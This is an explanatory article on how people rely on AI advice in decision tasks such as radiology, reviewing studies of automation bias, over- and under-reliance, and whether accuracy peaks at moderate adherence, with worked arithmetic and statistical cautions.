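# Moderate reliance on AI advice and accuracy: what research on complacency and automation bias predicts

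## What would it mean for moderate engagement with AI advice to be best?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use this arrangement, partly in the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Because that person can lose accuracy both by rejecting good recommendations and by accepting bad ones, people might do best somewhere between ignoring the AI and always following it. A graph of accuracy against engagement would then be an inverted U, with accuracy highest at a middle level of engagement. Whether such a curve exists, and what would produce it, depends on how engagement and accuracy are defined.

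Radiology is medicine's hot spot for AI, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. In an invented example, three radiologists read the same 100 scans and answer one yes-or-no question about each, whether the patient needs further tests. An AI system gives the right answer on 90 of the scans. Working alone, all three radiologists would give the same answers and be right on 85. They differ only in how they use the AI. The independent reader never looks at the AI's answers. The deferential reader writes down a first answer, looks at the AI's, and always submits the AI's. The selective reader also writes down a first answer, but changes it to the AI's only some of the time.

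Accuracy here is the share of decisions that match the ground truth, the reference answer researchers use to score them. For a scan, that answer might come from a biopsy or from what happened to the patient over the next two years. Many questions that people now put to AI systems have no such reference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments as examples, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. A person may well rely too heavily on AI for these questions, but nobody can measure the accuracy of the resulting decisions, so the inverted U is a claim about tasks that have a right answer.

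### Agreement with the AI is not accuracy

Suppose the radiologists' unaided answers match the AI's on 83 scans, with both right on 79 and both wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 17, where the AI is right 11 times and the radiologists 6 times.

Adherence is the share of the AI's outputs that the final human decisions agree with. The deferential reader's adherence is 100 percent, and this reader is right on 90 scans, as many as the AI. The independent reader never consulted the AI but has an adherence of 83 percent, which looks like heavy reliance. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) object that several common measures can't be used to distinguish influence from coincidence because they leave out the person's first answer.

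To measure how AI output influences people's answers, researchers ask for an answer before showing the output and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers, 20 of which used some version of this procedure. It lets researchers see when people switch from their first answer to the AI's. They usually divide the number of switches by the number of cases in which the first answer and the AI's disagreed. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real jobs include no separate first decision.

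The selective reader switches on 10 of the 17 disagreements. The 100 scans then divide up as follows.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Scans | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 79 | agreed from the start |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 | agreed from the start, both mistaken |
| wrong | right | right | 8 | switched to correct advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 3 | rejected correct advice |
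| right | wrong | right | 4 | rejected wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | switched to wrong advice |

(Two other patterns, in which a reader abandons an answer that matches the AI's, are possible but do not occur here.) The selective reader finishes with 91 right answers and 93 percent adherence.

Now imagine a colleague who also switches ten times, but to all 6 of the AI's mistakes and to only 4 of its 11 correct answers. Adherence is again 93 percent and switching 10 out of 17, but accuracy is 83 percent, worse than that of the reader who ignored the AI. This colleague lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore treat the quantity and the quality of reliance separately. Guo and colleagues do something similar in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), where the reliance level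 is the probability that a person goes with the AI, regardless of the merits of the individual case.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, counted case by case. The selective reader over-relies on 6 scans and under-relies on 3, so one person can do both. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), however, reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer already matched the AI's, which would exclude the 4 shared mistakes and leave only 2 cases of over-reliance. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts all 6. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply the terms to overall rates, so that a person over-relies when they follow the AI more often than it is right. By that test, the selective reader over-relies and does not under-rely, because they follow the AI 93 percent of the time and it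 is right 90 percent of the time. From here on, both terms have the older case-by-case sense, except where a study counts differently.

Accepting a wrong output is also not always a lapse of judgement. If nothing in a scan suggests that a system with 90 percent accuracy has made a mistake, the reader's better choice is to follow the system, though this will sometimes lead to an error. Guo and colleagues criticise definitions that require people to accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, because these definitions conflate estimating how likely the AI is to be right with deciding well given what one has seen.

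The selective reader gets 91 scans right, more than the AI's 90 or the unaided radiologist's 85. This is called complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The deferential reader cannot achieve it, because someone who accepts all advice is only as accurate as the AI, as Schemmer and colleagues observe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker standard, which requires only that the pair be more accurate than the AI. A radiologist who is right on 95 scans alone and 92 with the AI's help would meet that standard, despite being less accurate with the AI than without it.

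### Four things that "engagement" can measure

Engagement with AI can mean adherence or switching, but it can also mean checking, which is gathering and attending to independent evidence on whether an output is right. A radiologist could check by going back to the image with the AI's answer in mind, or by pulling up last year's scan. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) uses the word in roughly this sense when it discusses whether people engage with an AI's explanation enough to verify its output. So does *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. It describes professionals as "engaged" if they questioned the AI's results against their own knowledge and then took those results into account.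 Finally, engagement can mean the amount of use, such as the number of scans on which a person consults the AI, or the hours a week they spend consulting it.

Suppose the selective reader checks the AI's output on the 17 scans where the two disagree, and nowhere else. The three readers then compare like this:

| Reader | AI answers opened | Adherence | Switching | Outputs checked | Right answers |
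|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 83% | 0 of 17 | 0 | 85 |
| Selective | 100 | 93% | 10 of 17 | 17 | 91 |
| Deferential | 100 | 100% | 17 of 17 | 0 | 90 |

The deferential reader gets the maximum score on use, adherence and switching, and zero on checking. Depending on the measure, this reader is either the most engaged of the three or hardly engaged at all. The selective reader checks some scans, but never the 4 on which reader and AI made the same mistake.

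Adherence, or how often people follow AI advice, does not measure how much they check it. If the AI makes no mistakes on a batch of scans, a radiologist who checks every output and agrees with each one records the same decisions as one who accepts them all without checking. The best level of adherence may also differ from the best level of checking. With a very accurate AI, a radiologist might do best by checking a great deal and still accepting nearly every output.

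Trust is an attitude, whereas these four are things people do. To trust a system is to be willing to be vulnerable to it because one expects it to do well. A radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may follow an AI she distrusts, and another may trust the AI but overrule it on a scan he knows well. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

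### Between people, between cases, over time

Even after someone has picked a measure, "a middle level is best" remains ambiguous. It may be a claim about people. If fifty radiologists were ranked by adherence, those in the middle might be the most accurate. Adherence may not be the cause, because radiologists differ in other ways too. If the strongest readers overrule the AI now and then, beginners almost never do, and a few weak but stubborn readers ignore it, the middle group will be the most accurate because it contains the strongest readers. A beginner who took this as advice and began to overrule the AI more often would probably become less accurate.

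The claim may instead be about the cases that one person handles. On a single yes-or-no scan, the reader either ends up with the AI's answer or does not, so adherence cannot be moderate. The claim therefore needs either groups of scans or a quantity that comes in degrees, such as minutes spent checking or the weight of advice. Campagner and colleagues describe the weight of advice as a measure for numerical judgments. It is the distance a person moves from the first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A radiologist who first puts a child's bone age at 10 years, sees 12 from the AI and settles on 11 has given the advice a weight of one half. Comparisons between cases can mislead because cases differ in difficulty. Hard scans may well attract both more checking and more mistakes, which would make checking look harmful when it is not. Alberdi and colleagues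 (2009) argued that an operator's use of computer help depends on the details of each decision, the operator's skills and the computer's design, and that all of these can interact.

The claim can also be about one person over time. A radiologist new to the system might overrule it too often, then learn where it is dependable, and some months later stop looking closely, so that accuracy peaks partway through. The amount of use matters most in this version. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgement that can develop with extended use. Either can arise without the other. A peak in accuracy would be hard to attribute to engagement, because an updated model or a different mix of patients could also change accuracy over the same months. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis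 reviewed measure reliance one interaction at a time, and the two describe how reliance develops over time as under-explored.

### Arithmetic, attention or trust

If accuracy peaks at a middle level of agreement with the AI, the simplest explanation is arithmetic and involves no psychology. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans, anyone who agrees with it on all 100 repeats its 10 mistakes, and anyone who agrees on only 60 must reject at least 30 correct answers. A perfect score requires agreement on exactly 90, and Schoeffer and colleagues derive a formula for how the best possible score falls as agreement moves above or below that number. The formula gives only the best possible score, and people may do much worse. It also covers only how often people follow the AI, not how much they should check its advice.

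A different sort of explanation is that people have limited attention for checking AI advice. A radiologist who checks too little will miss the AI's mistakes, but one who checks everything may run short of time and concentration for the rest of the work. Researchers who study automation use two terms for checking too little. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures can go unnoticed. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission error, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the AI didn't mark it, or to a commission error, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the AI marked it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the empirical studies of both and proposed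 a single model centred on attention. The studies covered automation from before 2010, in aviation among other fields, so applying their findings to present-day AI advice needs justification.

The last candidate is miscalibrated trust. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Researchers have long used the idea to study supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed, as a pilot does with an autopilot. People who trust a system too little tend to reject good advice, and people who trust it too much tend to accept bad advice, so accuracy should be highest when trust matches what the system can do. That level of trust need not be moderate, and it is very high for an AI that is right on 99 scans in 100.

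These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If the peak comes from arithmetic, it should move when the AI's accuracy changes but not when the radiologist's workload increases. If it comes from attention, a heavier workload should move it. If it comes from miscalibrated trust, telling people accurately where the AI tends to go wrong should bring those at both extremes closer to the peak.

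## Has moderate engagement been found to give the most accurate decisions?

No published study appears to have shown that people who engage moderately with AI advice make the most accurate decisions. Such a study would need correct answers to score the decisions against and at least three levels of engagement, because two can show only a rise or a fall. The few studies that meet both conditions used rough proxies for engagement or compared only a handful of people. Researchers have reported inverted-U patterns, with a peak at moderate AI use, but in creative work, which has no correct answers. There is better evidence for each side of the peak separately. In some experiments people lost accuracy by following AI advice too rarely, and in others by following it too often.

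### The nearest attempts

The most direct test is to rank people by adherence and see who is most accurate. *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Glaucoma Diagnosis* reports this comparison for four doctors, who disagreed with the AI on between 13 and 21 of 400 cases, an adherence of about 95 to 97 percent. The second most adherent doctor was the most accurate, the third most adherent was the least accurate, and the researchers found no correspondence between the two rankings. However, the study was very unlikely to detect one with only four doctors whose adherence differed by at most two percentage points.

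In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 participants online. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the instructions attributed to an AI, and the participant had to accept it or mark it as wrong. The researchers had actually prepared these figures by hand to control the mistakes, and experts had already established the correct ones. Only the last seven tables were scored, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

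Beck and colleagues compared participants by two things related to engagement, attitude to AI and time spent on the task, but not by adherence. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation, and the researchers divided them into quarters by their answers. The two more sceptical quarters were more accurate than the two more favourable ones. Sceptics accepted fewer of the wrong figures, though they also rejected more of the correct ones. Time spent on the task was a crude sign of checking. People who spent longer were more accurate in a regression that took account of attitudes and demographics, but the raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The researchers report no peak in accuracy at a middle level of either measure.

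The sceptics' advantage depends heavily on how often the supposed AI was wrong. Four of its seven figures were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would score 43 percent and one who rejected everything would score 57 percent. In a task like that, even indiscriminate suspicion can improve accuracy. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same suspicion could easily lower it.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) comes closer to comparing a middle condition with two extremes. It gave an AI one of three roles. The Recommender stated its recommendation outright, while the Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate supported the decision less directly. With the Recommender, people rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice more often, and the Devil's Advocate had the opposite effect. When the AI performed poorly, the Analyzer reduced both kinds of error. When the AI performed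 well, people accepted wrong advice less often with the Devil's Advocate than with the Analyzer, and rejected correct advice less often with the Recommender. These results give some support for an inverted U if the Analyzer is treated as the moderate condition, but the three roles differ in kind, and the experiment doesn't establish that they are low, middle and high amounts of the same thing.

The study with the most suitable design measured the quality of ideas rather than the accuracy of decisions. In *Human–AI synergy*, Cristofaro and Giardino randomly assigned 123 product innovators to work with no AI, moderate AI assistance or high AI assistance. They report an inverted U, in which moderate assistance led to the ideas that experts rated most original and most feasible. The group without AI worked on paper while the other two worked online, so the improvement from no AI to moderate assistance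 could partly reflect the change from paper to screen. A larger problem here is that following an AI affects originality and accuracy differently. Ideas become less original when many innovators adopt the same suggestion, but radiologists who all adopt the same correct diagnosis are all still right.

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) studied people who look like ideal moderate users but did not measure their accuracy. The participants labelled social media data with the help of AI suggestions. They most often described their trust as moderate, said they verified discrepancies, and changed an average of 16 percent of their first labels after seeing the AI's. About 52 percent of their final labels still differed from the AI's. Without an independent ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether this reflected good judgement, badly written prompts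 or mistakes by the AI.

### People who would gain by following the AI more

If accuracy peaks at some level of reliance, people below that level would do better by following the AI more often. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that real workers can be below it. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, the worker picked a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

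The workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that some of them would be invited back at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned about a third of them to a group where the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again.

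Workers switched less when their switching was made visible, on 26.2 percent of all images compared with 30.5 percent when it was private. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. Almog assigned the conditions at random, so differences in skill between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

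Workers whose switching was visible might still have been better at choosing which AI advice to reject, but not by enough to make up for the lost switches. To test this, Almog took the data from workers whose switching was private and undid 14 percent of their switches at random. This reduced their accuracy gain from seeing the AI's answers from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switching was visible. The workers with visible switching were therefore no better than chance at choosing which additional recommendations to reject.

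Almog's figures give four points on a curve of accuracy against switching, although the last one is a calculation and not an observation:

| Share of all images on which the worker switches | Accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.3% | First answers, before workers saw the AI's |
| 26.2% | 76.4% | Workers whose switching was visible |
| 30.5% | 79.1% | Workers whose switching was private |
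| About 47% | 85% | A worker who switched at every disagreement |

Average accuracy keeps rising as workers defer more to the AI, and it is highest when they defer completely. Almog's paper does include an inverted U, but it comes from a formal model of how workers decide, and the experiment compared only two levels of switching. Of the workers with private switching, 24.7 percent were more accurate than the AI. They may have been able to tell good advice from bad, but luck also plays a part over only 50 images. If all the images were equally hard, a worker whose true accuracy was 80 percent would get 43 or more of them right about one time in five.

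The workers had reason to fear looking dependent on the AI. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate other workers' profiles, with money at stake for picking accurate workers, they penalised three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer. An employer who monitors how often staff follow an AI could unintentionally cause the same loss of accuracy.

Under-reliance can also be worst where AI advice is most valuable. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the researchers varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability from person to person. Participants using the aid were always less accurate than they would have been with the best strategy, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough as its quality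 improved.

Even experts motivated to win relied too little on AI more often than they relied on it too much. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced human players agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, teams failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.7 percent of opportunities and were misled by wrong ones in 1.5 percent. The teams were more accurate than either the humans or the AIs alone. But when one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer in nearly 60 percent of cases. Those teams relied too little on one AI because the other agreed with them, a pattern that a single scale of adherence cannot represent.

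### People who would gain by following it less

If an AI gets worse, people can end up relying on it too much without changing their habits. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public datasets with 1,074 participants in total. In one of them, people chose chess moves with an AI's help over thirty trials. For one group, the AI's quality dropped from 80 percent to 20 percent after the twentieth trial. In the ten trials before the drop, 70 percent of this group's final choices were good. That fell to 21 percent in the next five trials and recovered only to 33 percent in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from the advice and not from harder positions.

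Two of the other datasets mixed 19 correct pieces of advice with 5 misleading ones. In an art task, non-experts' accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51 percent before they saw the advice to 34 percent afterward. Dermatologists' accuracy on such cases fell from 51 to 44 percent. The dermatologists' data come from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where correct advice raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. Because correct advice was almost four times as common, the doctors' overall accuracy still rose by about 1 point. With a higher share of misleading cases, the same behavior could have lowered it.

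The art task also shows why it is hard to fix one kind of error without causing the other. Participants who did better on the misleading cases tended to do worse on the cases where the AI was right, with a correlation of −0.42 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Some people seem to have been generally reluctant to switch, which protected them from bad advice but also made them miss out on good advice. The association was weaker among the dermatologists, so it may depend on expertise or on the task. Liu concludes that resistance to wrong advice should never be reported without performance under correct advice. This seems right, because on the 5 misleading cases alone, the most stubborn participant would appear to be the best decision-maker.

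Changes to the procedure can produce the same trade-off. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, 2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Beck and colleagues found a trade-off in the other direction. When participants who rejected a figure also had to supply the right one, they rejected fewer figures, letting more mistakes through but wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68 percent against 66, but did not differ in the regression.

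The experiments found people on both sides of a possible peak, but this is weaker evidence for an inverted U than it may seem. The tasks and participants differed, and the AIs varied widely in accuracy. Joining Almog's rising slope to Liu's falling one would produce a curve that describes no group of people. To show an inverted U, a study would need to find it within one task and with one AI.

### Why a curved line does not establish a peak

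Suppose a researcher did have data on adherence and accuracy for several hundred people using the same AI. The usual way to look for an inverted U is quadratic regression, which fits a curve of the form

accuracy = a + b × adherence + c × adherence²

to the data. If c is negative and statistically significant, the fitted curve bends downward, and researchers often conclude that accuracy peaks and then declines.

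That conclusion doesn't follow, because a quadratic curve with a negative c must eventually come down, even if the real relationship rises steeply and then flattens. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist who writes about statistical errors, shows in *Two-lines* (2017) that under realistic conditions quadratic regression can indicate a U-shape every time in data generated from a logarithm, which only rises.

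The problem has already appeared in research on AI use. *Unlocking creativity with artificial intelligence* reports that moderate collaboration with AI leads to more creativity than low or high collaboration. Part of its evidence is a survey in which 188 workers in creative industries rated their AI use from 1 to 7 and their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic regression gave an inverted U. Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed the survey in *Bending Over Backwards* and concluded that the U was spurious. About 38 percent of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on AI use, and fewer than 10 percent scored between 6 and 7. The fitted curve followed the steep rise in creativity among the many light users, which made it decline at high levels of use. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users and reran the regression, the decline disappeared, although all the heavy users were still in the data.

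Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, splits the data at a breakpoint and estimates one straight line for the low values and another for the high values. For an inverted U, the first line must have a statistically significant upward slope and the second a statistically significant downward slope. The lines do not have to meet, and the true relationship does not have to consist of two straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope on its side. Simonsohn sets the breakpoint with what he calls the Robin Hood procedure, which strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one to give a real U the best chance of being detected.

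The creativity survey failed the test by a wide margin, with a p-value of .81 against the usual threshold of .05. This does not prove that creativity keeps rising with AI use, because the sample has so few heavy users that a real decline would be easy to miss. Simonsohn's criticism covers only the survey, not the two experiments in the same paper. The two-lines test can also give false positives. Yair Heller found a case in which it did so about 20 percent of the time because the data were noisier in one segment than in the other, and Simonsohn now recommends standard errors that allow for this.

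Spurious peaks are a particular danger with AI advice because accuracy is likely to rise quickly with reliance and then level off, even if complete deference is the best policy. Someone who switches to the AI's answer first where they feel least sure will gain a lot from the first few switches and less from each one after that. A quadratic regression fitted to this pattern could peak at moderate reliance and wrongly suggest that following the AI in moderation is best.

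### What could create or hide a peak

A peak in accuracy at moderate engagement may pass the two-lines test and still be caused by something else, such as task difficulty. In *Guided By AI* (2024), 392 participants did an easy or a hard version of a simulated contact-tracing task, most of them with AI suggestions. Those given the hard version used more suggestions, although their suggestions were less accurate. Pooling the two groups could therefore make heavy use look harmful.

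Recording people's answers before they see advice helps separate the effect of the advice from differences that already existed. In a trip-planning dataset that Liu reanalysed, people seemed to cope much worse with misleading advice when the task was more complex. Much of that difference was already present in their first answers to the same cases, and once Liu accounted for those answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant.

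Difficulty can reverse the relationship between time spent on a task and accuracy. In Beck and colleagues' regression, people who spent longer were more accurate. But when the researchers compared tables instead of people, excluding two unusually hard tables, accuracy was slightly lower on the tables that took longer. Both results can be true because a confusing table slows everyone down.

Skill causes a similar problem, because skilled people also tend to be better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants classified videos as "flowing" or "stalled" with an AI's help. Those who performed best at baseline were more likely to agree with the AI when it was right and to disagree when it was wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced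 physicians most often followed the advice when it was wrong, and when it was right, they most often failed to change their diagnosis. People who make few errors of either kind end up with adherence close to the AI's true accuracy, so a peak in decision accuracy at that level may only reflect the skill of the people there.

The benefit of AI also varies with skill. Exploratory analyses in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggested that the AI helped mainly on difficult cases and mainly among physicians who were less accurate without it. The best level of adherence may therefore differ between physicians. Averaging accuracy curves that peak at different levels of adherence gives a broad, flat hump or no visible peak.

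Careless participants distort the ends of the curve. In a yes-or-no task where the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a participant who clicks at random will agree with the AI on about half the cases and be right on about half, which makes low adherence look very inaccurate. A participant who accepts every answer unread will score 90 percent, which makes high adherence look very accurate. In Beck and colleagues' task, where most of the scored figures were wrong, the same behavior would score 43 percent and make accuracy fall steeply at the high-adherence end. Researchers often deal with carelessness by excluding people who give the same response every time. Beck and colleagues did this as a check on one of their analyses, and its main findings did not change. In a study of the inverted U, however, it would be a mistake to exclude everyone who always accepts the AI's answer, because those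 people make up the high-adherence end of the curve.

Grouping people into low, moderate and high engagement can hide a real peak in accuracy or create a false one. Suppose accuracy peaks at 95 percent adherence, and a researcher puts everyone above 80 percent in the high group. That group includes both the peak and the decline beyond it, so its average may well be the highest of the three, and accuracy will seem to rise with engagement throughout. If engagement instead has no effect and the three groups differ only by chance, the moderate group will still have the highest accuracy one time in three.

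The last problem is that AI advice may have influenced the reference answers themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled texts with suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They adopted the suggestions so readily that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose significantly. The tasks were subjective, but the same could happen with scans. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 scans in 100. If the experts who wrote the reference answers had seen its output and adopted 4 of its 10 mistakes, it would appear to be right on 94. A radiologist who correctly rejected those 4 mistakes would be marked wrong on them, and the apparent best level of adherence would rise from 90 percent to 94. If the experts had adopted all 10 mistakes, accuracy would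 no longer appear to fall at high levels of adherence.

Agreement among annotators cannot replace independent reference answers. Beck and colleagues note that studies of AI-assisted labelling often use agreement to measure quality, and that it may overstate quality when all the annotators have seen the same suggestions. The same caution applies to agreement between clinicians and an AI. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, Campagner and colleagues found agreement rates as high as 81 percent, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between the studies.

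### An experiment that could find the peak

Randomly assigning the level of engagement itself would remove most of these problems. Almog's experiment shows that this is possible, since making switching visible changed how often people switched while the images and the AI stayed the same. A fuller version could have five or more groups, with a penalty for each switch in some and a bonus in others, so that some groups end up well below the expected peak and others well above it. Average skill, carelessness and difficulty would then be about equal across the groups.

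Testing the effect of checking requires a separate experiment, or a second factor in the same one. Researchers could randomly vary how many of the AI's outputs each person must compare with the evidence before answering, or how many seconds it takes to open that evidence. If they simply told participants to override the AI in, say, 10 of 100 cases, participants might infer that the AI makes 10 mistakes. Telling them that the number was drawn at random would help prevent this.

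Reference answers should come from a source the AI could not have influenced, such as a biopsy, or from experts who recorded their judgements before the AI saw the cases. One group should work without AI, because people and AI systems sometimes make the same mistake independently, and only such a group can show how often. Researchers should compare participants by the level of engagement they were assigned, not the level they reached, because the more skilled participants could otherwise sort themselves into the middle again. Repeating the experiment with a more accurate and a less accurate AI would show whether the peak in accuracy moves.

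The experiment would have to be large, because accuracy may decline only slightly past the peak. In the earlier example, the selective radiologist was right on 91 scans and the deferential one on 90. Almog's estimate of a 2.7-point loss had a standard error of 0.8 points, far too imprecise to detect a 1-point difference. A similar experiment would need roughly five times as many participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, or more than 2,000 people for a single comparison between two levels.

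## Could simple arithmetic produce the peak?

Arithmetic alone can make accuracy peak below complete adherence, but only for people who can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, people who can't tell do best by accepting every output, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. For people who can sometimes tell, the peak moves toward complete adherence as the AI becomes more accurate, and is soon too high to call moderate.

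### The best possible score and the likely one

Schoeffer and colleagues derive the relation between adherence and accuracy for decisions with two options, such as whether a patient needs further tests. A person can get the right answer by accepting a correct AI output or by overriding a wrong one, which means giving a different final answer. Overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer because only one other option remains.

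Let a be the AI's accuracy and A the person's adherence, both written as fractions. If A is smaller than a, the person has accepted fewer outputs than the AI got right, and must have overridden at least a − A correct ones. If A is larger than a, the person must have accepted at least A − a wrong ones. In both cases the gap between A and a is the smallest possible share of mistakes, so

best possible accuracy = 1 − |A − a|

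On a graph, this ceiling rises in a straight line to 100 percent at A = a and then falls in a straight line, forming an inverted U with a sharp tip.

Someone with no discrimination, however, accepts the same share of the AI's correct outputs as of its wrong ones. This person is right on A × a of the decisions by accepting correct outputs, and on (1 − A) × (1 − a) of them by overriding wrong ones. Adding the two gives

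expected accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A

This is a straight line. If the AI is right more than half the time, the line rises from 1 − a, where the person overrides everything, to a, where the person accepts everything, with no peak in between.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on 7 decisions out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its outputs. If the person can perfectly tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, they accept exactly the 7 correct outputs and score 100 percent. If they can't tell them apart at all, their expected score is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 58 percent. If they reject three correct outputs, they score 40 percent. A person who can't tell the outputs apart would have scored 70 percent by accepting everything, so accepting 7 of 10 is a poor choice for them, even though the highest possible score peaks at that rate.

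The two radiologists with 93 percent adherence, working with an AI that is right on 90 scans in 100, show the same spread. At that adherence, scores can range from 83 to 97 right answers, and a reader who couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would average about 84. The selective reader got 91, while the colleague who switched to all 6 of the AI's mistakes got 83.

Real participants can end up close to the straight line. Schoeffer and colleagues apply their formulas to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right about 67 percent of the time. In one condition, participants' adherence was 86 percent and their accuracy 61.5 percent, slightly below the 62.5 percent expected from someone who can't tell the AI's correct advice from its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues say these participants over-relied on the AI because their adherence was above the optimal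 67 percent, but that level is optimal only for someone who can pick out the AI's mistakes. If these participants had cut their adherence to 67 percent without getting better at spotting mistakes, their accuracy would have dropped to about 56 percent.

People who override the AI only when their own first answer was different also can't reach the ceiling's tip. In the radiology example, the reader and the AI made the same mistake on 4 scans, so the reader had no reason to question those. A reader who resolved all 17 disagreements correctly would be right on 96 scans. The shared mistakes therefore raise this reader's best adherence from 90 to 94 percent.

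### How often overrides must be right

In a two-option task, each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each wrong override takes one away:

final accuracy = a + correct overrides − wrong overrides

The selective reader overrode the AI 7 times, and 4 of those overrides were right, so their score is 90 + 4 − 3 = 91. To do better than the AI, a person has to be right on more than half of their overrides.

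A person who overrides too often cannot do better than the AI, however skilled they are. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100 outputs. Someone who overrides 20 of those outputs will at best correct 10 mistakes and spoil 10 right answers, so the accuracy stays at 90 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person cannot beat an AI with accuracy a if their adherence, the share of its outputs they follow, is below 2a − 1. This threshold is 40 percent for an AI with 70 percent accuracy and 80 percent for one with 90 percent accuracy.

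People can also beat the AI by luck, which could create a misleading peak. In the example with ten decisions, someone who chooses at random which 7 outputs to accept has an 18 percent chance of scoring higher than the AI. Someone who overrides just one output at random has a 30 percent chance. With 100 decisions and an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, someone who overrides five outputs at random still has about a 31 percent chance. A researcher who looked only at the people who beat the AI would therefore find many of them at high but incomplete adherence, even if none of them could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The average accuracy of everyone at that level of adherence would still be below the AI's.

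Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove when a person and an AI achieve complementarity, meaning that the pair is more accurate than either alone. They assume that people keep every answer on which they and the AI already agree. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats both exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person is more accurate, more than half of their switches to the AI's answer must be right.

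They then examined seven sets of clinical data. In three of them, clinicians with AI support were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided clinicians, and the unaided clinicians had been more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when clinicians kept their own answer despite the AI disagreeing, they were right only 39 to 49 percent of the time.

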